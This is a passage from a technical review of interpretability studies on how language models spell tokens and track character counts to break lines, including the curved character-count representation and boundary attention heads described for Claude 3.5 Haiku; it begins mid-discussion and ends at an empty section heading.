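Hiraoka and Inui conclude that later letters are harder, but they also found that among tokens of 5 to 14 letters, long ones were about as easy to spell as short ones. If a model got each letter right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would correctly spell 90% of five-letter tokens but only 75% of fourteen-letter ones. One explanation is that most mistakes happen early and affect the letters after them. A model that leaves out the i in "libert" and writes "l b e r t" has every letter from the second on in the wrong place. The rest of a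 long token, often a common ending such as "-ation", may add few new mistakes.

### Probing the next letter at each layer

Hiraoka and Inui trained MLP probes on the residual stream after each layer to find where in the network the next letter becomes readable. Each probe used the vector at the position just before that letter. For the third letter of "token", the text ended in "t o", and the probe predicted the "k" from the vector at the "o". For the first letter, it used the vector at the preceding colon.

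In most of the models, the probes did fairly well in the early layers, worse in the middle, and then suddenly much better. Hiraoka and Inui call the layer where accuracy, averaged over the second to fifth letters, rises most sharply the breakthrough. It comes about 45% of the way through LLaMA3-8B, around layer 14 of 32, and later in Gemma-7B. After it, accuracy kept rising until it was close to the model's own spelling accuracy. The rise was smaller in Amber. Any curve has a steepest step, but the breakthrough stayed at about the same layer when slashes replaced the spaces between letters.

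In LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B, accuracy also dropped between the embedding and the first layer, and Hiraoka and Inui suggest that this layer may disrupt the letter information. A simpler explanation is that the embedding and the later layers were measured at different positions. The first point on the curve seems to come from the embedding of the token to be spelled, since the colon's embedding is the same in every prompt and so contains no information about the first letter. The later points come from another position, which has no information about the token until an attention head copies some there.

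The dip in the middle layers doesn't have to mean the model loses the letters either. The token's own vector remains at its position, and attention heads in later layers can still read from it.

### What the neurons and attention weights add

Hiraoka and Inui next looked for neurons in the MLPs that help the model choose the right letter. Let a be a neuron's normal activation, and P(v) the probability of the correct letter when the neuron is set to v. With P′ as the slope of P, the neuron's attribution score is:

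(a / 20) × [P′(a/20) + P′(2a/20) + … + P′(a)]

A neuron's score is calculated by raising the neuron from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adding up the effects on a letter's probability. The total is roughly the difference between the letter's probability with the neuron at its normal value and with the neuron at zero. If the probability of k is 0.9 normally and 0.7 with the neuron at zero, the score is about 0.2. A neuron counted as a spelling neuron for a letter position if its score was in the top 1% for at least 750 of 1,000 tokens.

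The spelling neurons were concentrated in the middle layers and near the end of the network. Neurons for the first letter were mostly in the middle, loosely in line with the breakthrough, while those for later letters were more often near the end. The first letter also had the most neurons specific to it. Hiraoka and Inui infer that models start spelling with a general mechanism and then rely on neurons more specific to each token.

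The selection rule makes the second half of this hard to test. No letter is correct at a given position for anywhere near 75% of tokens, so the rule excludes a neuron that only promotes k. It also excludes a neuron that helps with "libert" and few other tokens. The rule therefore finds neurons that support spelling in general, for example by favouring single letters over longer tokens, and misses any that store particular spellings. When Hiraoka and Inui grouped the cases by letter instead of position, they found the neurons mainly in the layers just before the output.

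Attention weights are better evidence of what happens at the breakthrough. For 1,000 tokens that each model could spell, Hiraoka and Inui measured the attention from the token, the colon and the written letters to the token being spelled, averaged over all heads in each layer. In three of the four models, this attention peaked at the breakthrough layer. Amber was again the exception. This pattern is consistent with heads at that layer copying information about the token to the position where the model writes the next letter.

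Attention weights show where a head reads from, but not what it copies. Blocking attention to the token from a given layer onwards would be a stronger test. If LLaMA3-8B could still spell the token when the block began at layer 20, but not when it began at layer 10, it would have to be copying information it needs for spelling between those layers.

The match also doesn't show where the model computes the spelling. In the early layers, the MLPs at the token's own position could extract its letters from the embedding, and the breakthrough would then only move those letters. Hiraoka and Inui probed the embedding and the positions where the model writes, but not the token's own vector in the middle layers.

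### Stored spelling or coming answer?

Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the layers reconstruct spelling information that the embedding lacks. But they probed the vector from which the model produces the next letter. If LLaMA3-8B writes the correct letter, this vector must contain enough information at the last layer to identify it, so a successful probe there adds little to what the spelling test already shows. They themselves suggest that the final layers may act like a language model for characters.

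The letters already written also help predict the next one. After "l i b e r", the next letter is probably t or a, even without the original token. The probes on later layers could use this information, while the embedding probes had to predict the fifth letter without the first four. So part of the gap between the two kinds of probe, which grows at later letters, may not come from stored spelling.

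Models do use separate letters in this way. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models quiz questions split into single characters. They compared the models' internal vectors with the embedding table and checked whether the original tokens were among the five best matches at any position. At the best layer, this recovered about 96% of the tokens in Gemma-2-9B and between 51% and 71% in the other two models. When they removed the direction for the recovered token from an early layer onwards, the models answered far fewer questions correctly. These models had received complete words, though, while a model partway through spelling a word has only the first few letters.

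Several controls could separate these explanations:

- A probe trained only on the letters written so far would show how far they predict the next one. The random-vector baseline of Itzhak and Levy worked in a similar way.
- Pairs of tokens with the same beginning would remove this help. After "l i b", the next letter is r in "library" and e in "liberal", and only the original token can tell the model which.
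- A probe for the fifth letter, applied when the model is about to write the third, would test whether the vector holds the whole spelling or just the coming answer.
- The same probe on the token's own vector, in a sentence that doesn't ask for spelling, would measure what the model represents regardless of the task.

Another standard check, from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), gives each word a random label and tests whether the probe can learn these labels. This detects memorisation, which Hiraoka and Inui already guarded against by testing on unseen tokens.

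Acharya and colleagues ran a version of the last control with questions about a single letter. They compared the word's own tokens in a neutral sentence with the position just before the model answers. The table shows how far linear probes for a word's last letter exceeded the baseline of about 55%, averaged over 16 models.

| Position of the probe | No worked examples (points) | Three worked examples (points) |
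|---|---|---|
| Last token of the word, neutral sentence | +31.4 | +29.6 |
| End of the neutral sentence | +11.5 | −0.4 |
| Answer position, after the question | +35.6 | +39.3 |

In the neutral condition (second column), ordinary sentences replaced the worked examples. The last letter could then be read at the word itself but no longer at the end of the sentence, so it reached the final position only when the prompt asked for it. In prompts without examples, about 70% of the improvement from asking depended on the question being about the last letter. Asking a different question about the word's characters contributed only 8%. This suggests that the final position mostly holds the upcoming answer rather than a copy of the whole spelling.

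The pattern across layers resembles the one in the spelling task. About 10% of the way through the layers, the last letter was briefly readable at the answer position in models of every size. It became readable again past the halfway point, and this second rise was much stronger in larger models. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, the answer position scored lower than the word's own tokens (25.7 points above the baseline against 30.7), while in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 it scored higher (43.4 against 34.4). The network may have computed something new, combined several tokens of the word, or put existing information into a form that a linear probe can read. The probe results are consistent with all three, so Hiraoka and Inui's reconstruction is possible but unproven.

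### Why is the fourth letter harder than the whole word?

A model that correctly writes "l i b e r t" may still fail when asked directly for the fourth letter of "libert", even though the spelling contains the answer. The direct question requires the model to do more at once.

When a model spells a token in order, the text already shows "l i b", so the model can find the next letter without working out which one is fourth. Each letter also gets its own pass through the network. To name the fourth letter directly, the model has to turn "fourth" into a position, find the letter there and output it, all in a single pass. This requires information about which letter is at each position. Embedding probes recover that information poorly, especially towards the middle of a token, where Hiraoka and Okazaki found accuracy below 50%.

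Acharya and colleagues found a similar limit at the answer position. When they asked for the letter at a given position, the probe's accuracy was only about 67% in the best of the 16 models, against a baseline of 17%. The models' own answers were about as accurate as the probes, so there was no sign that the models had identified the letter but failed to output it. By contrast, LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens without a mistake, so it must have written the fourth letter correctly for at least that share. The comparison is rough because the words were different and many of Acharya and colleagues' words consist of several tokens.

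Spelling knowledge also fails to carry over to questions about whether a word contains a given letter. In *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma2-9B could spell 97.4% of 814 single-token words but often answered yes when asked about letters that weren't there. For some letters, wrong yes answers far outnumbered correct ones, by more than ten to one in the worst case. This ratio exaggerates the problem for rare letters. If only 10 of the 814 words contained a letter and the model got all 10 right, 100 wrong yes answers would outnumber the correct ones ten to one but affect only an eighth of the other words. Still, a model that looked up the spelling before answering should make very few such mistakes.

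If the difficulty is in using the letters in a single step, writing them out first should help. Xiong and colleagues tested this on 1,000 common words, asking models to delete a letter, insert a letter after a given one, or replace one letter with another. Their new method had the model spell out the word, edit the separate letters, and then join them again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Gemma2-9B.

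| Prompt | Delete | Insert | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worked example | 46.3 | 6.1 | 29.3 |
| Request to reason step by step | 58.4 | 10.2 | 44.4 |
| Spell, edit, join | 76.9 | 51.0 | 69.4 |

GPT-3.5 improved even more on insertion, from 15.9% with one example to 89.8% with the method. A general request to reason step by step helped much less, so the gain isn't just from writing more text. But the method also divides the task into fixed stages, so some of the gain may come from that rather than from the visible letters.

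The spelled-out letters were correct at least 99.3% of the time and the edited letters about 90% of the time, but the joined word was correct only about two-thirds of the time. Some of the final errors turned the result back into a familiar word, such as "movies" instead of "moviesq".

Spelling knowledge also seems to be tied to the forward direction. Rabe and colleagues asked two models to reverse words. Neither ever succeeded, and both consistently gave the original order, such as "wheat" instead of "taehw". This is weak evidence, because a model can write "wheat" by repeating the word without spelling it. Acharya and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for the letter just before a given one, such as the letter before t in "cat". With three worked examples, their probes beat the baseline in only 8 of the 16 models, and by at most 19 points. They didn't also ask for the letter just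 after a given one, so their results don't show whether the direction makes the difference.

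## How does a model keep count of the characters in a line?

To wrap text at a fixed width, a model has to add up the lengths of all the tokens since the last line break without writing down any intermediate results. It doesn't need to know which letters the tokens contain.

### Token lengths in the embedding

A linear regression can predict a token's length from its embedding. In the blog post *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, Neel Nanda reports that this recovers the number of characters "very cleanly" for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, if he excludes outliers such as a token made of 512 spaces. The regression finds a single direction for length. Moving an embedding along it by a fixed step adds one character to the predicted length, whether from three to four or from four to five.

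This seems to conflict with the linear probes of Acharya and colleagues, which predicted the exact length of only about 37% of words. Many of those words consist of several tokens, but the scoring also matters. A prediction of 5.4 characters for a six-character token is close, but it rounds to 5 and counts as wrong. Hiraoka and Okazaki scored their MLP's predictions both by exact match after rounding and by mean squared error. The table gives the square root of the mean squared error as the typical error.

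| Embeddings | Mean squared error | Typical error (characters) | F1 for exact length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.35 | 0.6 | 75.4 |
| BERT (uncased) | 1.52 | 1.2 | 42.7 |
| Word2Vec | 9.48 | 3.1 | 26.9 |

BERT's embeddings encode a token's length to within about one character, but often not exactly. In a running total, these errors largely cancel if some are too high and others too low.

It is less clear whether models use Nanda's direction. In the model he studied, changing it strongly affected whether the model ended lines after 80 characters. A reader of the post tried the same with Pythia-70M, which also keeps its lines roughly equal in length. Neither removing the direction nor adding more of it changed the line breaks much. Nanda and the reader both suspected that models have several directions for length.

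In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the token embeddings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku encode token length. They averaged the embeddings of all tokens of the same length, from 1 to 14 characters. The averages lay roughly on a circle, with an additional wave in a third dimension. Removing one direction would flatten this arrangement but leave many of the lengths distinguishable. The first layer also has latents for short, medium and long tokens. On some common tokens, none of these latents is active, and they suspect feature absorption, in which a more specific latent activates in place of a general one.

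### The line-wrapping task

Source code, chat logs, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so training data contains many such line breaks. In text wrapped at 80 characters, about one token in 19 is a line break. Even very small models learn to predict these breaks. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Michaud and colleagues, who grouped the skills of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model into clusters and found line-break prediction among the top 400.

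For their own test, Gurnee and colleagues removed all line breaks from a collection of prose and wrapped it again at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. Each line ends at the last word that fits. At a width of 40, the first three lines of the Gettysburg Address end with "years ago our", "this continent," and "in Liberty, and".

The model can narrow down the unstated line width from the lengths of earlier lines. The first line has 34 characters, and the next word, "fathers", would have made it 42, so the width is between 34 and 41. The second line has 40 characters, so the width must be 40 or 41. By the third line, Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width. Even with a perfect count, a model would still make some errors because it can't always predict the next word.

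### A curve in six dimensions

A token's character count is the number of characters since the last line break, including the token's own. Gurnee and colleagues first used a linear probe to predict this count from the residual stream. After layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from 0), the probe had an R² of 0.985, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

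The model represents the count mostly within six dimensions, rather than along a single direction like the one for token length in Nanda's regression. Gurnee and colleagues found this by averaging the layer 2 vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If the 150 averages lay on a straight line, one direction would account for all of the variation, but it took six to account for 95%. Within these six dimensions, the averages form a continuous curve, called the character count manifold, which looks like a helix in the first three dimensions and twists in a more complex way in the other three.

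The probe could still do well because it only needs a weighted sum of the vector's entries that rises steadily with the count. Such a sum can rise steadily along a curve that twists through several dimensions, just as height does along a spiral staircase.

The first sign of the curve came from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several layers. Of its 10 million latents, ten track the character count. Each is active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges get wider further along the line. Most counts fall within two ranges, so the relative strength of the two latents indicates the count. The latents resemble place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular place.

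When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the vectors from these ten latents alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks. Dictionaries of three sizes also produced latents with similar ranges. The first-letter results were less stable, since a wider dictionary led to more absorption. Some of the character-count latents did split. Of three that cover about 20 to 45 characters, one is active at every line width, one is more active on wide lines, and one is more active when the count is close to the end of the line.

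### Why a curve?

There are two simpler ways to represent 150 counts, and each has a serious drawback.

If the model placed all counts at equal distances along one direction, the vector for 150 would have to be about 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Neighbouring counts must be far enough apart for the model to tell 41 from 42 despite noise, so the vector for 150 would drown out everything else in the residual stream. The model also rescales vectors before each layer uses them, which removes most differences in length and leaves mainly differences in direction.

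The other option is a separate dimension for each count, which would take 150 dimensions. It would also make a slightly wrong estimate look like a completely different count, because the vector for 42 would be as different from the vector for 43 as from the vector for 120.

A curve in a few dimensions avoids both problems. All its points can have similar lengths, neighbouring counts have similar vectors, and distant counts are far apart. But fitting so many counts into so few dimensions has a side effect, which a simplified version of a construction by Gurnee and colleagues shows. Arrange 150 counts evenly around a circle and give the count at angle θ this vector with five entries:

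v(θ) = (1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5

Every such vector has length 1. For two counts separated by an angle d, the cosine similarity is:

(1 + 2 cos d + 2 cos 2d) / 5

Neighbouring counts are 2.4 degrees apart. The similarity is 0.65 for counts 15 apart, 0 for counts 30 apart and −0.25 for counts 45 apart, then rises to 0.2 for counts on opposite sides of the circle. Gurnee and colleagues found the same rise and fall between the vectors for Haiku's counts and call it ringing. With more dimensions, the similarity could fall off faster and the ripples would be narrower. Waves like these describe Haiku's real curve well. They capture at most 10 percentage points less of its variation than the same number of principal components, which capture as much as any set of directions that size can. The fit is imperfect partly because the real curve is stretched, with later counts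 closer together.

A curve also makes some calculations easier. In the example, multiplying by one matrix rotates every vector by the same angle, which adds the same number to every count. On a straight line through the origin, multiplication can only stretch or flip the positions. Haiku uses this kind of shift to compare the count with the line width, as the next section explains.

### How attention heads add up the lengths

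An attention head's weights always add up to 1, which makes it hard to count characters. If a head gave equal weight to each token in the line "a new nation, conceived in Liberty, and", it would get the average token length, about 4.3 characters, but a line twice as long could have the same average.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple way around this. The head gives each token since the last line break a small, fixed weight α, and all the remaining weight goes to the line break itself. The line break contributes nothing to the output, while each token contributes a vector in one fixed direction, with a length proportional to its number of characters. If the tokens so far have lengths l₁ to lⱼ, then:

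weight on the line break = 1 − αj

output = α (l₁ + l₂ + … + lⱼ)

The output is now proportional to the total. The table shows the calculation for the third line of the Gettysburg Address, with α = 0.05 and each word as a single token. A word's length includes the space before it.

| Token | Length | Character count | Weight on the line break | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
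| new | 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| nation | 7 | 12 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| , | 1 | 13 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| conceived | 10 | 23 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| in | 3 | 26 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Liberty | 8 | 34 | 0.65 | 1.70 |
| , | 1 | 35 | 0.60 | 1.75 |
| and | 4 | 39 | 0.55 | 1.95 |

Dividing the output by 0.05 gives the character count. But this head would have no attention weight left after 20 tokens, and a smaller α would shrink the differences between counts. The head would also place all counts on a straight line, with the drawbacks described above.

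Haiku's real heads are less exact but work together. In layer 0, five heads do most of the counting. Each one attends to the line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens, and the heads switch at different points in the line. The average token is a little over four characters long, so whether a head has switched gives a rough estimate of the character count. If the head still attends only to the line break, the current token must be near the start of the line, and if it no longer attends to the line break at all, the token must be at least a certain number of tokens into the line. The head then refines the estimate using the lengths of the tokens it attends to.

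Gurnee and colleagues describe one head that attends to the line break for about the first four tokens, then shifts its attention to roughly the last four to eight.

| What the head attends to | Effect on the count |
|---|---|
| The line break only | favours 5–20, suppresses 30–80 |
| Recent tokens only | favours about 40 |
| Recent tokens only, mostly under 4 characters | also favours 10–35 and suppresses counts above 40 |
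| Recent tokens only, mostly 5 characters or more | makes the opposite correction |

When some attention remains on the line break, the effect is a mixture of these. At the first comma in the example line, the head still attends mostly to the line break, so it favours counts of 5 to 20. The true count is 13. By "and", the ninth token, the head attends to recent tokens instead. These are of about average length, so it favours counts of about 40, and the true count is 39. In "it is up to us to do it", the eight tokens total only 23 characters, and the correction for short tokens lowers the estimate.

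One such head can't produce the whole curve. Its output is a linear function of the vectors it attends to, so it can't be more curved than they are, and in layer 0 each head's output is nearly a straight line. The model produces the bends by adding the outputs of several heads. For example, suppose one head's output changes only over the first eight tokens, and another's changes only after that, in a different direction. Their sum moves in the first direction and then turns toward the second. Each further head can add another bend.

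The estimate from the five heads in layer 0 has an R² of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with 11 heads from the first two layers. The heads in layer 1 again use token lengths, and can also read the first estimate from the residual stream and refine it. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this analysis because the heads affect the count about four times as much, so their account is incomplete.

### How precise is the count?

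After layer 1, probes trained to predict the exact count are typically off by about five characters. This is consistent with the linear probe's R² of 0.985. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, their standard deviation would be about 43, and that R² would leave a typical error of about five.

Five characters is roughly one token. With eight characters left in the line, this estimate would often be too imprecise to determine whether a six-letter word fits. The error is probably smaller near the start of a line, since the latents cover narrower ranges there. Gurnee and colleagues also compared probes after layers 0 to 3 and found that each layer separated neighbouring counts more sharply than the one before.

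### Does the model use the curve?

Gurnee and colleagues ran two causal tests of whether the model relies on the count. In the first, they set the part of the vector in the count's subspace to zero at one early layer, and removed random subspaces of the same size for comparison. Removing the count greatly changed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. So the model uses this subspace for line wrapping and little else, at least in this text.

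The second test changes the count. In one prompt with lines of up to 50 characters, the last line has reached 42 and the next word should be "aluminum". With its space and a full stop, this takes ten characters, so the model should break the line. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average vector for 42, m₄₂, with the average for another count c:

x′ = x − m₄₂ + m_c

Changing the count within the six dimensions, in three neighbouring early layers and for the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. With c = 30, for example, the word would fit easily.

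This is good evidence that the model uses the curve, although it comes from a single prompt. The average vectors may also contain information besides the count. In the wrapped texts, a count of 120 occurs only in lines at least that wide, so m₁₂₀ could include information about wide lines. Averaging over texts with a single line width would avoid this problem.

### The curve in open models

Most of the work on Haiku is hard for outsiders to repeat because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same curve in models that anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line and first measured how often each model predicted a line break where one was due.

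GPT-2 models of every size got only 12% to 20% correct. Gemma 2 reached 71% to 78%, and Qwen3 reached 61% to 68% at 1.7 billion parameters and above. Size alone doesn't explain these differences, because Pythia-410M scored 63.8% and the much larger GPT-2 XL scored 19.7%. Sinii and Balagansky think the training data matters more, particularly the amount of formatted text in it, but they didn't test this directly.

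They then fitted a linear probe at every layer and applied principal component analysis to the average vectors at the best one.

| Model | Best layer | R² of the probe | Variation in three dimensions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4 |
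| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8 |

The stronger models have a smooth, ordered curve like Haiku's. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, latents from public sparse autoencoders also cover overlapping ranges of character positions. For example, one Llama latent is most active around character 62. The top 20 latents in each model together cover nearly the whole line. Automatically written descriptions of these latents often didn't mention that they track position.

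The main differences from Haiku are that the probes are less accurate, the best layer comes later, and three dimensions are enough instead of six. The difference in layers is hard to judge because Anthropic hasn't published how many layers Haiku has, but layer 5 of Llama's 32 is still fairly early.

The choice of text may partly explain all three differences. Every line had the same width, so the number of characters remaining was always 150 minus the count, and a probe could read either quantity. In Haiku, the remaining characters become available later than the count. Using a single width also leaves out variation that might have added dimensions to Haiku's curve. Repeating the test at many widths would show how much the fixed width matters.

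R² is also a poor measure of how well a model can count. Pythia-160M has a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410M, but it predicted only 36.1% of the line breaks, while Pythia-410M predicted 63.8%. Gemma 3 4B has a low R², although every Gemma 3 model tested predicted at least 63.9%. The shape of the curve may be one reason. If the counts made one full turn around a perfect circle, a linear probe that read only the circle's two dimensions would reach an R² of 0.61, even without noise, because the end of the line would lie next to the beginning.

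The curve does turn like this in the open models. T-Tech, where Sinii and Balagansky work, published a web version of the study that estimates one full turn about every 155 characters in Llama, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3, which is nearly the line width. However, principal component analysis tends to find slow waves in any smooth curve over a fixed range, so the match may come from the method and not from the models. None of these experiments changed the count to see whether the line breaks moved. The results are therefore evidence that the open models represent the count this way, but not of how they compute it or whether they use it to break lines.

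### Curves for other quantities

Two other studies from 2026 suggest that models don't represent every ordered quantity as neatly as Haiku represents the character count. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examined curves for concepts such as years in Llama 3.1 8B. Latents again covered overlapping stretches of a curve, but no small group captured the curves as well as Haiku's ten latents capture the character count.

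In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. Bracket depth and table columns each varied mainly along one direction, indentation needed two or three, and the size of numbers formed no orderly curve. They count bracket depth as a replication of Haiku's curve, which is doubtful because in Gemma 2 2B the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction and only depth 0 stood out. That pattern mostly separates text outside brackets from text inside them, whereas Haiku's curve keeps many different counts apart.

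## How does a model decide that the next word will not fit on the line?

To break lines in the right places, a model has to compare the character count with the width of the line and the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prompts wrapped at 50 characters. In one, the last line so far is "element with atomic number 50, also called", and the next word should be "tin". In the other, which is the prompt from the previous section, the atomic number is 13 and the next word should be "aluminum".

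| Quantity (in characters) | "tin" | "aluminum" |
|---|---|---|
| Character count | 42 | 42 |
| Line width | 50 | 50 |
| Characters remaining | 8 | 8 |
| Next word, with the space before it | 4 | 9 |
| Line length if the word is added | 46 | 51 |
| Correct next token | " tin" | line break |

Claude 3.5 Haiku isn't given any of these numbers, and the next word isn't in the text yet. The width is also less certain than it looks in the table because, as with the Gettysburg Address, the earlier lines only narrow it down. They have 49 and 47 characters, and given the words that follow them, the width could be anything from 49 to 52. At 52, "aluminum" would fit, even with a full stop after it.

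### Lining up two curves

Haiku represents the line width at the line breaks. Latents on each line-break token track the number of characters since the previous line break, and like the character count, these widths form a curve. The model seems to compute them much as it computes the count, but with partly different attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how it combines the lengths of several lines. It might take the longest, which would be 49 here, or an average weighted towards recent lines.

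To compare the count with the width, Haiku uses attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. An attention head has two learned matrices for deciding where to attend. Q turns the vector at the current token into a query, and K turns the vector at an earlier token into a key. The inner product of the two is the attention score, and a higher score means more attention. If cᵢ is the vector for a character count of i, and wₖ the vector for a line width of k, then:

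score(i, k) = (Q cᵢ) · (K wₖ)

Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for each count and width and compared the probes' directions. In the residual stream, each count is most similar to the equal width, but the cosine similarity is only about 0.25. Multiplying the directions by a boundary head's matrices raises the similarity to close to 1, and a count i then best matches a slightly larger width, i + ε. A random head in the same layer showed almost no pattern. The boundary head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the count is a little below the width.

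The circle from the previous section shows why this works for any width. There, neighbouring counts are 2.4 degrees apart, and one matrix can rotate all of them by the same angle. Suppose the widths lie on the same circle and Q moves each count forward by ε characters. With r = k − i for the characters remaining, the score is:

d = 2.4° × (r − ε)

score = (1 + 2 cos d + 2 cos 2d) / 5

The score depends on r but not on i or k separately. A count of 42 in a line of 50 gives the same score as a count of 92 in a line of 100.

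If the model instead represented counts and widths along straight lines from the origin, the score would be proportional to their product, i × k. At a count of 42, a width of 150 would score three times as high as a width of 50, even though the wider line still has plenty of room. No fixed threshold on this product could identify nearly full lines.

### Why one head is not enough

The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues found that one such head had similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The formula above reproduces this ambiguity if the head's offset ε is 11, halfway between 5 and 17. The table shows the formula's scores for three heads with invented offsets.

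| Characters remaining | ε = 5 | ε = 11 | ε = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 11 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 14 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 17 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The middle head can't distinguish 5 characters remaining from 17, but either of the other heads can. Having more heads also improves precision, because each head's score barely changes near its peak. Between 5 and 8 characters remaining, the first head's score falls by only 0.02, while the third head's score rises by 0.10.

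Haiku has boundary heads in several layers, usually in sets of about three with different offsets. In the set that Gurnee and colleagues examined most closely, one head's output varies most when 0–10 or 15–20 characters remain, another's when 10–20 remain, and the third's when 5–15 remain. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the three outputs forms a curve in two dimensions, with the numbers of remaining characters spaced evenly along it.

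Gurnee and colleagues ran the same two causal tests on this estimate as on the character count, with similar results. Removing the two-dimensional subspace mainly made Haiku worse at predicting line breaks, and changing the estimate in the "aluminum" prompt changed how likely Haiku was to break the line.

### Combining the space left with the next word

About a third of the way through the network, Haiku has latents that are active when a line boundary is approaching, regardless of the next word's length. Later latents also depend on that length. Some, called break predictors, are active only if the likely next word is too long to fit, and they raise the probability of a line break. Others suppress the break when the word only just fits.

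Gurnee and colleagues traced how latents influence each other in the "aluminum" prompt. The most influential latent was a break predictor, and its two main inputs were a latent for an approaching boundary and a latent that promotes the word "aluminum". Some break predictors also lower the probability of all long tokens. This is useful if the model has predicted the wrong word, because whatever comes next on the line has to be short enough to fit.

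To see how the two inputs combine, they averaged the vectors about 90% of the way through the network for each number of remaining characters and each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces and were only moderately curved. As a simplification, let each set lie on a straight line, with perpendicular directions u and w of length 1. With r characters remaining and a next word of length ℓ, the combined vector is:

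x = r u + ℓ w

Its inner product with w − u is:

x · (w − u) = ℓ − r

The model should break the line if the length of the next word minus the number of characters remaining is above zero. With eight characters remaining, this is 4 − 8 = −4 for "tin" and 9 − 8 = 1 for "aluminum". (Gurnee and colleagues print the reverse condition for a break, that the characters remaining are at least the word length, but that is when the word fits.) If both quantities lay along the same direction, the vector would contain only their sum. A four-character word with nine characters left and a nine-character word with four left would both give 13, although only the first word fits. A linear boundary can exist without the directions being exactly perpendicular, but the closer they are to parallel, the more easily noise can push a vector across it.

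On real text, a classifier using the boundary computed from the averages had an AUC of 0.91. Given one random position where a line break comes next and one where it doesn't, it scores the first higher 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors come from reducing the vectors to three dimensions. Others occur because the researchers used the length of the word that actually followed, and Haiku sometimes predicted a different word. The result shows that the information is available in a convenient form, but the researchers didn't test whether moving vectors across the boundary changes Haiku's prediction.

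An ideal model would also allow for uncertainty about the next word by transferring the probability of every word that doesn't fit to the line break. If "tin" and "aluminum" were equally likely in a line with eight characters left, it would give the line break a probability of one half. Haiku doesn't seem to do this. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a prompt, the distribution of predictions was quite different from the one for the wrapped version.

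A line break also gives a clue about the length of the next word. If a line breaks with eight characters left, the next word probably has at least eight letters, since a shorter word such as "tin" would have fitted along with the space before it. Haiku has latents for the number of characters left unused in the previous line, which would help it infer this.

### Visual illusions

If Haiku measures lines with particular attention heads, text that redirects those heads should disrupt its line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues looked at heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one and found, across a wide range of texts, that some attended to "@@" instead. Git, a tool that tracks changes to code, uses this string in its output to separate information about a change from the code itself, so a model may need to start counting after it.

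They then inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length. The heads attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and the insertion disrupted Haiku's prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt.

For comparison, they inserted 180 two-character strings at the same place, half of which were one character repeated. Most had a moderate effect, and the line break usually remained the most likely next token. Seven strings had a much larger effect: "@@", ">>", "}}", "||", ";|", two backticks, and a backtick followed by a comma. Most of these occur in code or as separators. Strings that drew more attention away from the line break tended to change the prediction more.

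A head that starts counting at "@@" would measure an earlier line as too short. This could explain why the line break becomes less likely, even though a shorter width might be expected to make Haiku break the next line sooner. A boundary head responds when the count is slightly below the width. If the apparent width were 25, a count of 42 would already be far past it, and the head might not respond at all.

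The illusion also worked when Haiku had to choose the shorter of two pieces of text. If one contained "@@", Haiku seemed to compare only the part after it, in whichever order the options appeared. This makes it less likely that "@@" affects only the choice of the next word in wrapped text. Still, the correlation with attention doesn't prove that the heads cause the whole effect, because strings from code could change Haiku's expectations in other ways. A stronger test would force the heads to attend to the line break again and check whether the original prediction returned.

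### Do other models use the same method?

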